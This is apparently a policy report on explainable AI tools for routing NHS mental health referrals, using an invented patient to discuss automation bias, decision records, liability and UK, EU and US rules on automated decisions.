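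Experiments with written cases may exaggerate automation bias, because nobody comes to harm if a participant is careless. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They trained a program to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did barely better than guessing. This result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it does not show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

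### What won psychologists' trust

The study closest to mental health triage, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, 2025), interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for the Danish online therapy service. The psychologists thought aloud as they used four invented patients to try out the readable model that recommends one of four treatments.

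The psychologists particularly liked three features. One was a chart with a rounded shape for each treatment, showing its probability and the range around it. They mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly. They also liked seeing the factors for a treatment beside the factors against it, and seeing reasons expressed as totals from questionnaires they already used.

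None of this shows that the clinicians made better decisions. Kelly gave the psychologists no figures on the model's accuracy and did not compare their choices with and without it. One said they trusted the model more after using it because "I agree with it, or it agrees with me". That kind of trust will grow just as much when the model and the clinician make the same mistakes. Another was undecided about the first patient and adopted the model's recommendation, which could have been good use of advice or automation bias. Kelly had also designed the model and its screen, and people tend to be polite about a tool when its designer is interviewing them.

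One episode suggests how a reason might improve a decision. The fourth patient had low scores on every questionnaire, and several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and the main reason shown was that the patient had ticked a box to report one. "Oh, didn't see that," said one psychologist. The reason was useful because it pointed to a fact in the record that anyone could check. But this was only one invented patient, and the model's suggestion was right.

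The psychologists also set conditions. All five wanted the patients' own written comments, which the model did not use, and several wanted to be sure it considered suicide risk. One was comfortable letting it confirm that patients should go on to an interview, but not letting it reject them. That condition would be hard to apply to routing, because recommending one team for Leah also steers her away from the others.

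### Choosing what the screen shows and when

Asking clinicians to record their own view first is the best-supported way to limit automation bias, though the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people, including doctors, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect when they came first. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found no overall harm from seeing the AI's answer first. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a version of GPT-4 either before or after writing down their own assessment. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that was not significant. Doctors with conventional resources averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points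 better.

These results are compatible. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial, so deferring to it rarely did harm. A service that does not yet know how often its tool is wrong about small groups has more to gain from independent judgement. It should also withhold the nurse's first answer from the tool, so that the tool does not repeat that answer and appear to confirm it independently. Everett and colleagues had told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but saw signs in the transcripts that it did not.

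**Evidence for and against.** If the screen shows only passages that favour early intervention, the nurse has to find the case for the perinatal team herself. Showing that the recent birth counts against the recommendation would give her part of that case. The psychologists in Kelly's study liked this layout, and GPT-4 in Everett and colleagues' trial also set out points of agreement and disagreement. Neither study isolated the layout's effect, so the argument for it is mainly that the nurse needs to answer why the patient should go to early intervention rather than the perinatal team.

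Showing the second-choice team has an uncertain effect. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed the first one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, far more often than those who saw a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options looks complete and so discourages people from considering others. The comparison is weak because the diagnosis was wrong on a different small set of cases in each format (seven for the list, five for the diagnosis alone). Triage also differs from radiology in that the nurse already knows the possible teams. Hiding the perinatal team's 0.24 would leave her worse informed, but the display should include "none of these" and give evidence for the second choice as well as its name.

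A tool could save time by explaining only its uncertain recommendations. Kelly proposes a traffic light based on conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of answers instead of one. If the method works as intended, then in, say, 90% of cases the set includes the team that past practice would have chosen. A set containing one team would get a green light, and a set with two or more, such as early intervention and perinatal for Leah, would get amber. An empty set would get red, meaning that the tool has no recommendation. More drastically, the tool could withhold some recommendations, which *From model failure to system harm* lists as a way to reduce automation bias.

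If a service explains only the amber cases, the danger lies in the green ones. Suppose that a tool and a panel of clinicians disagree on 50 of 200 referrals, and that 43 of these are among the 60 that got an amber light. Explaining only the ambers would cut the number of explanations by 70% and still cover most of the disagreements, but the other seven would get a green light and no reasons. Those seven are likely to include the cases where the tool relied on a shortcut, such as a team's name in the heading of a letter, because that would make its confidence very high. Staff should be able to open the reasons for any recommendation, and a service could also display them for a random sample of green cases.

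### What checking costs

Services usually buy such a tool to save time, and checking its reasons uses up some of that time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who gave their own view first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds when the AI's view came first. That difference could have been due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure. At a single point of access with 60 referrals a day, an extra 92 seconds per referral would add 92 minutes of staff time a day.

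Reading explanations also takes time. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At 250 words a minute, the difference is about 30 seconds per case, or half an hour over 60 referrals, not counting time spent checking quotations.

AI assistance may not save time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, but the difference was not significant, and the two groups' diagnostic scores were nearly the same. Those cases were short, whereas a triage tool is mainly meant to spare clinicians from reading long records. That saving conflicts with the advice to form a view first, because the nurse has to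 read the record to form one.

How much a nurse reads before opening the tool could depend on the length of the record. The median Oxford record, at about 1,400 tokens, would take around four minutes to read, so she could read all of it first. The longest, at 50,000 tokens, would take two and a half hours. For a record that long, she could read the GP's letter, write down a provisional team, and then use the tool to find the relevant old notes. Checking also has to be quick, or it won't happen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. A link from each quotation to the dated note it came from may therefore help more than a longer explanation.

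### The simulated triage meeting

CHRONOSIG's designers planned an experiment that would have tested many of these points on real triage. They intended to form simulated MDTs of mental health professionals and give them past referrals that the model had never processed. One MDT would triage the cases with the tool, and another would triage the same cases without it.

The main outcome was to be the difference in time spent on each patient. The researchers would also measure how far members of each MDT agreed with one another, and how far the two MDTs agreed, to check for automation bias. They would look for cases in which the tool consistently differed from clinicians. A patient working as a researcher would observe which facts members used in the meetings, whether they justified their decisions, and why they disagreed. The group has since moved on to other tasks, and there appear to be no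 published results.

Such an experiment could show whether the tool shortens meetings and changes MDTs' decisions, but not, by itself, whether the changes are improvements. If the MDT with the tool sent Leah to early intervention and the other chose the perinatal team, the tool might have misled the first MDT or supplied a fact that the second had missed. The two MDTs might also have disagreed anyway, as the Norwegian centres did over identical referrals. Time is also a risky main outcome, because an MDT could shorten its meetings by approving every recommendation without discussion.

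A stronger version would use several MDTs and have each of them triage some cases without the tool, some with its recommendation alone, and some with its recommendation and reasons. Only a comparison of the last two conditions would show what the reasons add. An independent panel would decide beforehand which teams were acceptable for each case, and the researchers would include a known share of cases that the tool got wrong, perhaps 10 in 40, including some where it was confident. They could then measure how often each MDT accepted right and wrong recommendations, and how many minutes it took.

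## Who is responsible for a routing decision, and what must be recorded

If a tool recommends the wrong team for Leah, the nurse follows the recommendation and Leah comes to harm, then in England the NHS trust that employs the nurse will usually be responsible. The tool can't be, because it has no legal personality. The nurse may also face questions from her managers and her professional regulator. Whether that is fair depends on what she could have known when she made the decision, and a later investigator can only find that out if someone recorded it.

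### What a nurse can fairly answer for

People normally blame someone for a mistake only if she could have known about it and acted differently. To be held responsible for following a routing tool's recommendation, a nurse must therefore be able to judge the basis for it in the time she has. If she can't, the service should either give her the means to judge it or hold someone else responsible.

Whether a nurse can fairly be held responsible for a routing decision depends as much on the time she has as on the tool's explanation. A nurse who triages 60 referrals in six hours has six minutes for each. A typical Oxford record takes about four minutes to read, which leaves two for the tool's reasons and the decision. She could fairly be held responsible for that decision. With the longest records, she could check only the letter and the passages the tool picked out. She would be responsible for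 misreading one of those passages, but it is hard to see how she could be responsible for missing the decisive note from six years ago if the tool never showed it to her.

When the record is short, she can read the letter and decide for herself without the tool's reasons, and she is then responsible in the same way as before the tool arrived. But a service that buys a tool to save reading time expects her to rely on it for whatever she no longer reads, so it can't also hold her responsible as though she had read everything.

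In November 2026, the American Medical Association similarly argued that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It wants developers and healthcare organisations to have their own distinct responsibilities.

### When every mistake looks catchable

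Showing the tool's reasons could make it easier to blame the nurse for a wrong decision. Suppose the tool highlights the words "EI referral" in the heading of a letter, and she accepts its recommendation of early intervention. Months later, an investigator who knows this was the wrong team sees the highlighted heading and concludes that she should have noticed the mistake. The investigator couldn't have said that if the tool had shown only a score. The investigator is also looking at a single highlighted passage, whereas the nurse would have seen 300 that day, at five per referral.

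The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. In healthcare, the usual term is "liability sink". Showing a triage tool's reasons could easily put a clinician in this position, because a supplier can add highlighting to a poor tool and then point out that a clinician reviewed the evidence.

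Experiments give this objection some support. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, showing clinicians what a biased AI had relied on did little to help them resist its advice, so an investigator who assumes that clinicians can easily spot a bad reason when they see it will often be wrong. People who judge clinicians afterwards also seem to be influenced by what the AI found. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors invented cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. More jurors sided with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the abnormality than if the tool had missed it too. The effect was weaker when jurors were told how often the tool was wrong.

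One reply is that hiding the reasons wouldn't protect the nurse. She would still have a duty to use her judgement, but with less information to base it on. English lawyers already treat a poor understanding of the tool as a point against the professional who used it.

Investigators can also test whether a nurse could have caught a mistake, instead of assuming she could. They could put the referral, with the screen exactly as she saw it, among 59 ordinary ones and ask ten of her colleagues to triage all 60 in the usual time. If eight make the same mistake, the fault is mainly in the tool or the workload, but if only one does, the nurse has more to explain. The test takes ten nurse-days, so it suits only serious incidents, and it works only if someone saved the screen.

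The objection therefore shows that displaying a tool's reasons is not enough to make a clinician responsible for the result, but it does not follow that tools should hide their reasons.

### What the National Commission recommended

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Medical Protection, which supports and indemnifies doctors, says the Commission recognised the risk that clinicians could become a liability sink and observed that they should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage.

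The Commission recommends a shared-responsibility model, in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that contracts between a manufacturer and a provider should set out the risk controls each side has promised. Frontline staff should then not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For Leah's trust, the contract might require the supplier to warn staff about text the tool has not read, and the trust to give them time to act on the warning.

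The public's main conditions for accepting AI included human oversight, strong safety standards and openness about when the NHS uses it, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). But a clinician who has to oversee an AI tool without time to do it becomes a liability sink, meaning she is held responsible for the tool's errors. Jennifer Dixon, whose charity the Health Foundation did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely.

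On transparency, the Commission wants better information for patients and the people who use AI devices. Neil Lawrence, who chaired its technology working group, said developers need to be honest about uncertainty so that patients and clinicians can judge when to question an output. That is close to asking for interrogable tools, but a general statement of a tool's limits would not tell the nurse why the tool chose early intervention for Leah.

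Medical Protection complains that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof of negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly treat software as a product, so Medical Protection argues that clinicians could take the blame for software errors. It gave the same warning in an earlier report, which New Law Journal covered in *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. Medical Protection has an interest here because it defends doctors against claims, but patients also have reason to worry. If a court decided that Leah's nurse had acted reasonably and that the tool was not a product, Leah might get no compensation from either the nurse or the manufacturer. That risk would give her lawyers an incentive to argue that the nurse had been careless.

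MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on which AI tools count as devices and how strictly to regulate them. It also says a full plan is due by spring 2027. Accepting the recommendations has therefore not yet changed what a trust must do when it buys a routing tool.

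The consultation could matter a great deal for routing. The Commission found that many suppliers declare their own AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device, so regulators know little about the risks. Some routing tools may not count as medical devices. NHS guidance on indemnity gives triage, alongside note taking, as an example of an "administrative and operational" use of AI. That label may suit a tool that books appointments, but a tool that picks a team based on a description of a possible delusion influences which treatment the patient gets.

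### Who would pay if Leah were harmed

In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law is likely to apply to new technology, published a statement on AI harms, which does not bind courts. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's analysis for clinical negligence cases, concludes that the existing Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, still applies. Under this test, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professionals would have supported what she did. A later case, Bolitho, added that their opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

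In Leah's case, a court would ask experts what a reasonable triage nurse would have done with that letter, that tool and that much time. The taskforce called the standard "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", which allows evidence about workload. But it concluded that failing to oversee a tool's output properly could be negligent, and that a professional who doesn't understand the tool well enough may be unable to show reasonable care. A nurse may also be criticised for refusing to use a tool. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours.

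The trust has a duty of care that it cannot pass to anyone else. Clyde & Co therefore concludes that the trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. If a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, the firm expects the trust to argue that there was no negligence and the claim should fail. It isn't obvious how these two points fit together, and no court has yet had to decide.

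The trust could try to recover the money from the supplier, either under their contract or under a 1978 law that lets defendants share the cost. A patient who sued the supplier directly could find it hard to prove what went wrong inside the model. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, warned that the parties may blame one another or have already shifted liability by contract.

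The nurse is unlikely to pay anything herself. The NHS organisation is the legal defendant, and NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against NHS organisations. In its AI guidance accompanying the Commission's report, NHS Resolution says its schemes cover the use of AI in treating NHS patients, even when staff use it in ways their employer has not approved. The schemes don't cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence. For an NHS nurse, being a liability sink mostly means losing her reputation, her job or her registration.

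The same guidance comes closest to an official requirement for interrogable tools. Organisations need to ensure that a tool's recommendation is "interpretable by the clinician", partly so that everyone can understand who was responsible for what if a patient makes a claim. Clinicians should always check an AI result before acting on it. NHS Resolution does not define "interpretable". Highlighting could look interpretable to a nurse even if it had no effect on the score, so a trust would have to set its own test.

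### The hazard log and the clinician as safeguard

Health software in England is subject to two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys the product. Both require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each organisation keeps a hazard log that lists what could go wrong, how severe and how likely it is, and what will reduce the risk. It then writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

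A hazard log entry for a routing tool might read: "A new letter arrives after the tool has processed the record. The tool recommends the wrong team. Control: triage staff check for new letters." This control depends on a nurse noticing a letter that the screen doesn't mention. If the log has 30 hazards and 20 of them list "clinician reviews the recommendation" as the control, the safety case relies on one person catching 20 kinds of mistake in six minutes.

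The standards do not require a tool to explain each recommendation, but a safety officer can use them to challenge entries like this. She can ask for evidence that staff catch the problem while working at their normal pace. If only two in ten nurses notice the missing letter in a trial, the control does little, and the supplier should add a warning or make the tool process the record again.

### The American rule on independent review

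In the United States, whether a tool shows its reasons can decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) notes that some clinical decision support falls outside the agency's oversight. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and software must meet four conditions to qualify:

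1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely mainly on them.

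A tool like Oxford's would easily meet the first two conditions. The third is less certain, because choosing a team is partly an administrative decision (the Act has a separate exemption for administrative software). The fourth is close to a legal version of the accountability argument. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it was built on and how well it performed in tests, and to tell users about missing or unexpected information in the patient's record. Software for time-critical decisions fails this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. A tool that sorted psychiatric emergencies would therefore probably be a device, while one for routine referrals might not.

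The 2022 version of this guidance expected exempt software to offer a list of options. In the January 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Leah's referral would fit this policy poorly, since at least two teams could reasonably take her.

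Under the rule, developers face less scrutiny if their software shows its reasons. A developer normally decides whether its own product is exempt, and nobody has to run deletion tests first. A tool with plausible but unfaithful explanations might therefore avoid the regulatory review that could have exposed them. The condition also concerns what the software is intended to allow, so a tool may meet it even in a clinic where nobody has time for review.

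### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union requires explanations as an additional duty for tools it already regulates. Its AI Act of 2024 places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it at work. If Leah lived in the EU, the supplier would be the provider and the hospital the deployer.

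A provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. The provider must also make human oversight possible, so that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. The system must log events automatically.

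The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, although the Act sets no minimum. The deployer must also monitor how the system performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The EU AI Act treats a triage tool as high-risk if it triages emergency patients, if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, or if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Under EU device rules, most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. A tool that routes routine referrals is not an emergency system, so it would have to meet one of the other two criteria to be high-risk. If it only chooses between teams and the supplier calls it administrative, it could meet none of the three.

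The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses that the Act names, and from 2 August 2027 to medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Commission has also proposed that the requirements should not apply directly to medical devices, so the later date may matter less. The duties do not bind a trust in England, but a supplier that also sells in the EU will have to build the logs and write the instructions, and an English buyer can ask for them.

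### What to save for each recommendation

NHS Resolution advises organisations to know which version of a tool was in use at any time, record how staff considered its output, and document their reasons for following or overriding it. The table shows a record for one referral based on this advice, with invented entries for Leah.

| What to save | Entry for Leah |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, its settings and the list of team remits | Model 3.1, remits dated 1 February |
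| Text the tool read, and when | GP's letter received Monday 16:40, and 14 old notes. Read Tuesday 06:00. Nothing cut for length |
| All scores | Early intervention 0.67, perinatal 0.24, eating disorders 0.09 |
| Reasons and warnings, as displayed | For early intervention: "certain the neighbours are discussing her". For perinatal: "had a baby seven months ago". No warnings |
| Clinician's first choice | Perinatal, Tuesday 11:31 |
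| Clinician's decision | Early intervention, Tuesday 11:34 |
| Reason for the decision | "Possible first episode. No urgent risk in letter" |
| Workload | 60 referrals that day, one nurse |

The service has to save the reasons exactly as the nurse saw them. Retraining can change the main reason for the same patient, and a language model may word its explanation differently each time, so nobody can reliably recreate the screen later. If the tool uses a language model, the record should include the instructions it received. If the EHR keeps every earlier version of each note, the service can list the documents and their versions instead of copying the text.

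Asking for a reason only when a clinician overrides the tool, as many services would, makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, which slightly but constantly encourages automation bias. It would also miss Leah's case, where the nurse changed her mind but her final decision matched the recommendation, so it would not count as an override. Asking for a one-line reason for every decision takes about 20 minutes a day for 60 referrals, at 20 seconds each. A service that can't spare the time could ask whenever the clinician's first choice differs from the final one, and for a random sample of the other decisions.

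The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. In England, patients usually have three years to bring a negligence claim from when they knew or should have known about the harm, and that period might not run while a patient lacks the mental capacity to claim. The trust also needs to be able to run the version of the model that was in use at the time. If the supplier hosts the model and retires versions after a year, the contract should guarantee access for longer.

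Staff may fear that managers will use the times in these records to discipline people who work quickly. Including the workload in the same record helps, because it shows that the nurse had six minutes per referral. The trust should also agree in advance who can look up a staff member's entries, and for what purpose.

### Leah's second letter

Suppose that on Tuesday at 08:50 Leah's GP sent another letter, saying that Leah had become afraid to be alone with her baby. The perinatal team would have seen her within two days, but the early intervention team, unaware of the urgency, booked her appointment for 12 days later. On the eighth day she went to an emergency department in crisis and was admitted to hospital.

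The nurse who routed Leah's referral did not override a correct recommendation, but without the decision record she cannot prove it. An investigator starting in June with Leah's EHR finds two letters, dated Monday and Tuesday, and a note that the nurse sent the referral to early intervention on Tuesday. The second letter seems to have been there for her to read. To find out what the tool had recommended, the investigator runs it on the letters and old notes, but the supplier has since updated it to version 3.4, which gives the perinatal team 0.71. The investigator would naturally conclude that the nurse overlooked a letter and overrode a correct recommendation.

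From the record, the investigator can see that the tool recommended early intervention, that it read the file almost three hours before the second letter arrived, and that the screen gave no warning. Running version 3.1 on the Monday letter and old notes reproduces the score of 0.67. Adding the second letter changes the scores to 0.58 for perinatal, 0.34 for early intervention and 0.08 for eating disorders. The tool would probably have recommended the right team if it had read the file again when the nurse opened it. The record also shows that the nurse had chosen the perinatal team before the tool's recommendation changed her mind.

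The investigator then asks why the tool didn't read the file again. The supplier's manual describes a setting that does this, but the trust had turned it off to save money. The trust's hazard log lists late letters, with "triage staff check for new letters" as the control, but nobody had tested whether staff did check. When ten colleagues triage the same referral among 59 others, two notice the second letter.

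The nurse is still partly responsible, because the letter had been in the referral inbox for 2 hours and 41 minutes and two colleagues found it. But the trust made the mistake likely and had the easiest way to prevent it. The supplier might also be partly responsible, because it allowed the setting to be turned off without adding a warning to the screen. Without the record, the nurse would have received nearly all of the blame.

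The record can't show whether the nurse forgot the second letter or never saw it. It also can't show that two days with the perinatal team would have kept Leah out of hospital, which she would have to prove on the balance of probabilities to win a claim. Clyde & Co warns that causation may be difficult to establish when nobody can reproduce what an AI tool would have generated if used properly. Here the saved version makes it possible to reproduce that output, but experts would still have to argue about whether the two days would have prevented her admission.

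The investigator can also search the other records for referrals where a document arrived after the tool read the referral but before the nurse made a decision. If the search finds 38 in four months, staff can open those documents the same day and check whether any other patient is waiting for the wrong team.

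## What patients are told and how they can challenge a decision

Even when a clinician has checked a tool's reasons against the record, often only the patient can say whether the record is right. The nurse missed the GP's second letter, but Leah could have told her that something was missing, because she had told her GP that she was afraid to be alone with her baby. If the service had written to Leah that Tuesday and listed the documents behind its decision, she would have had about a week to ring and ask why that fear wasn't mentioned.

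Patients also bear the delay when a decision is wrong. Smith and colleagues cite a Royal College of Psychiatrists survey of 535 British adults with a mental illness, in which 43% said the wait between referral and second appointment had made their mental health worse. (These are people's own accounts, and part of that wait comes after a team has accepted them.)

Poor communication about triage predates AI. Smith and colleagues write that the process often lacks transparency for patients as well as referrers. The Derbyshire audit showed that even the referrer may get no letter, and a GP who has heard nothing can't tell the patient much. A tool that saves its reasons at least makes it easier to tell people what those reasons were.

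Leah and the nurse both need the list of documents, but otherwise they need different explanations. The nurse needs every team's score, dated quotations and warnings about unread text. Leah needs to know which team is now responsible for her, which facts decided that, when the team will see her, and what to do if she gets worse before then. The 0.67 would probably mislead her.

### What patients and the public say they want

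In September 2024, the CHRONOSIG project held a 90-minute online discussion with 16 people who had used mental health services or cared for someone who had. They discussed a tool that would search records for people with difficult-to-treat depression. Smith and colleagues asked participants to compare it with QRISK, which doctors use to estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke.

One participant wanted to know "what factors the tool had taken into account" and suspected that the clinician might not know either. Several worried about the notes. One said that not all of a patient's story is on record, and another that their own history was spread over many places, some of which the GP could not see. There was also concern that telling someone they had a 32% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years could traumatise them. The group was positive overall, mainly because it hoped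 for shorter waits and fewer people stuck between services.

The participants all agreed that clinicians should use such a tool only as part of a consultation. That is hard at triage, because nobody in the service has met the patient yet. A GP could run the tool with Leah in the room, correct the record with her and then send the referral. For triage staff, the closest thing to a consultation would be to phone her.

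This was one small group, and it was not typical of the people a triage tool would affect. Of the 15 who gave their ethnicity, 13 were White British. The known ages ran from 35 to 71, so the group may have included nobody near Leah's age. The researchers recruited from two existing groups of paid co-researchers. One was attached to CHRONOSIG, and its members may have been more inclined than most people to like the idea. Two researchers with no earlier role in CHRONOSIG analysed the transcript, which guards against a biased reading of the discussion, but the choice of participants could still have skewed the findings.

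The National Commission's research included some of the people this group missed. A UK government summary published in June 2026 describes workshops with 11 people aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability, who discussed an AI triage and booking system among other examples. They wanted plain language, a person to speak to and a way to opt out. They also cared more about who would be accountable for harm than about technical explanations.

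In a separate poll of 2,214 UK adults, triage and prioritisation were the least acceptable uses of AI in the NHS, and removing human oversight made every use less acceptable. Respondents' priorities for regulation included explainability, safety and accountability. This does not necessarily contradict the workshops, because someone who cares little about technical details such as embeddings may still want to know why they are being sent to a particular team.

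Experts at one of the Commission's meetings pointed out the more basic problem that patients may not know AI has influenced their care, so they have no reason to ask about it. The Commission then recommended what the MHRA calls a "proportionate approach" to keeping patients informed. A notice on the trust's website would not have reached Leah, but a sentence in the appointment letter would be proportionate for a routing tool by almost any standard.

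### When UK law requires an explanation

Leah's right to an explanation under UK data protection law depends mostly on what the nurse did. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

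The rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only if a system makes a decision about someone, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and no human was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists access to medical interventions as one thing a significant decision can affect. Routing would often have a significant effect, since it determined whether Leah waited two days or 12. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that sorts arriving patients by predicted urgency without meaningful human involvement.

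If the rules apply, the service must tell the patient about the decision and let her give her views, have a human review the decision and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) adds that the explanation must concern her own case, so a general notice about how the system works is not enough.

For health data, much of the old prohibition survives. A service can make a significant, solely automated decision from a referral letter only if the patient explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it. The contract and legal routes also need a recognised reason of substantial public interest (ICO, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, 2026). Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if Leah thinks refusing will make her wait longer. A trust could argue that its general legal powers authorise automatic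 routing, but it would have to show that leaving out the clinician was reasonable and proportionate.

All of this guidance is still a draft. The ICO will use it to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's 2020 guidance with the Alan Turing Institute encourages organisations to explain AI-assisted decisions even when a person makes the final choice, but it is not a statutory code.

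### A review or a formality

The ICO's draft says that a human reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the data behind the recommendation. This applies to every decision, so spot checks don't count as human review for patients whose decisions weren't checked.

A triage screen might list 60 recommendations above a button that accepts them all. If a nurse opens six referrals, reads them properly, changes one and presses the button, the other 54 patients have each had a solely automated decision, even if the trust's policy says that a nurse reviews everything. Unless the trust has one of the special grounds for using health data in this way, it has probably broken the law in all 54 cases.

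Leah's nurse probably carried out a meaningful review, although she reached the wrong result. She chose a team before she saw the tool's answer, had about six minutes for the referral and was free to disagree. A review would be harder to call meaningful if the nurse had a 50,000-token record and read only the passages the tool highlighted, because the tool would have selected the evidence used to check its own recommendation.

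The table shows what Leah could demand under data protection law in each case.

| Leah's request | After a meaningful review | After a formality |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data, including any scores the trust has kept | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of a wrong fact | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation of this particular decision | No specific right | Yes |
| A fresh decision by a human | No specific right | Yes |

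A careful review therefore leaves the patient with fewer rights to challenge the decision. This makes some sense, because a person has already considered her case. But Leah can't tell whether her case received a meaningful review, and a trust that classifies its own reviews has an incentive to call them meaningful.

Recruitment shows that organisations can get this wrong. The ICO looked at employers' use of automated hiring tools and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. It said these employers needed more safeguards than its evidence suggested they had, as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

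It is also easy to examine the wrong decision. A nurse might read every letter carefully and choose every team herself, while the software sets the order in which she reads the letters. Her review of the choice of team is meaningful, but no human has reviewed who waits longest. If the order changes waits by days, it could be a significant decision in its own right.

The simplest solution is to give every patient an explanation and a way to object, whatever part the nurse played in the decision. The trust then does not have to argue about which category a patient falls into, but it still needs a lawful basis for any decision that nobody reviewed.

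### What EU law adds

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it harder for an organisation to use a formality to avoid the rules on automated decisions, or to give only a vague explanation. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a hospital could not avoid the rules simply by having a clinician approve whatever the tool recommended. However, the case involved two separate companies, and the Court has not ruled on triage.

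The second case, in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

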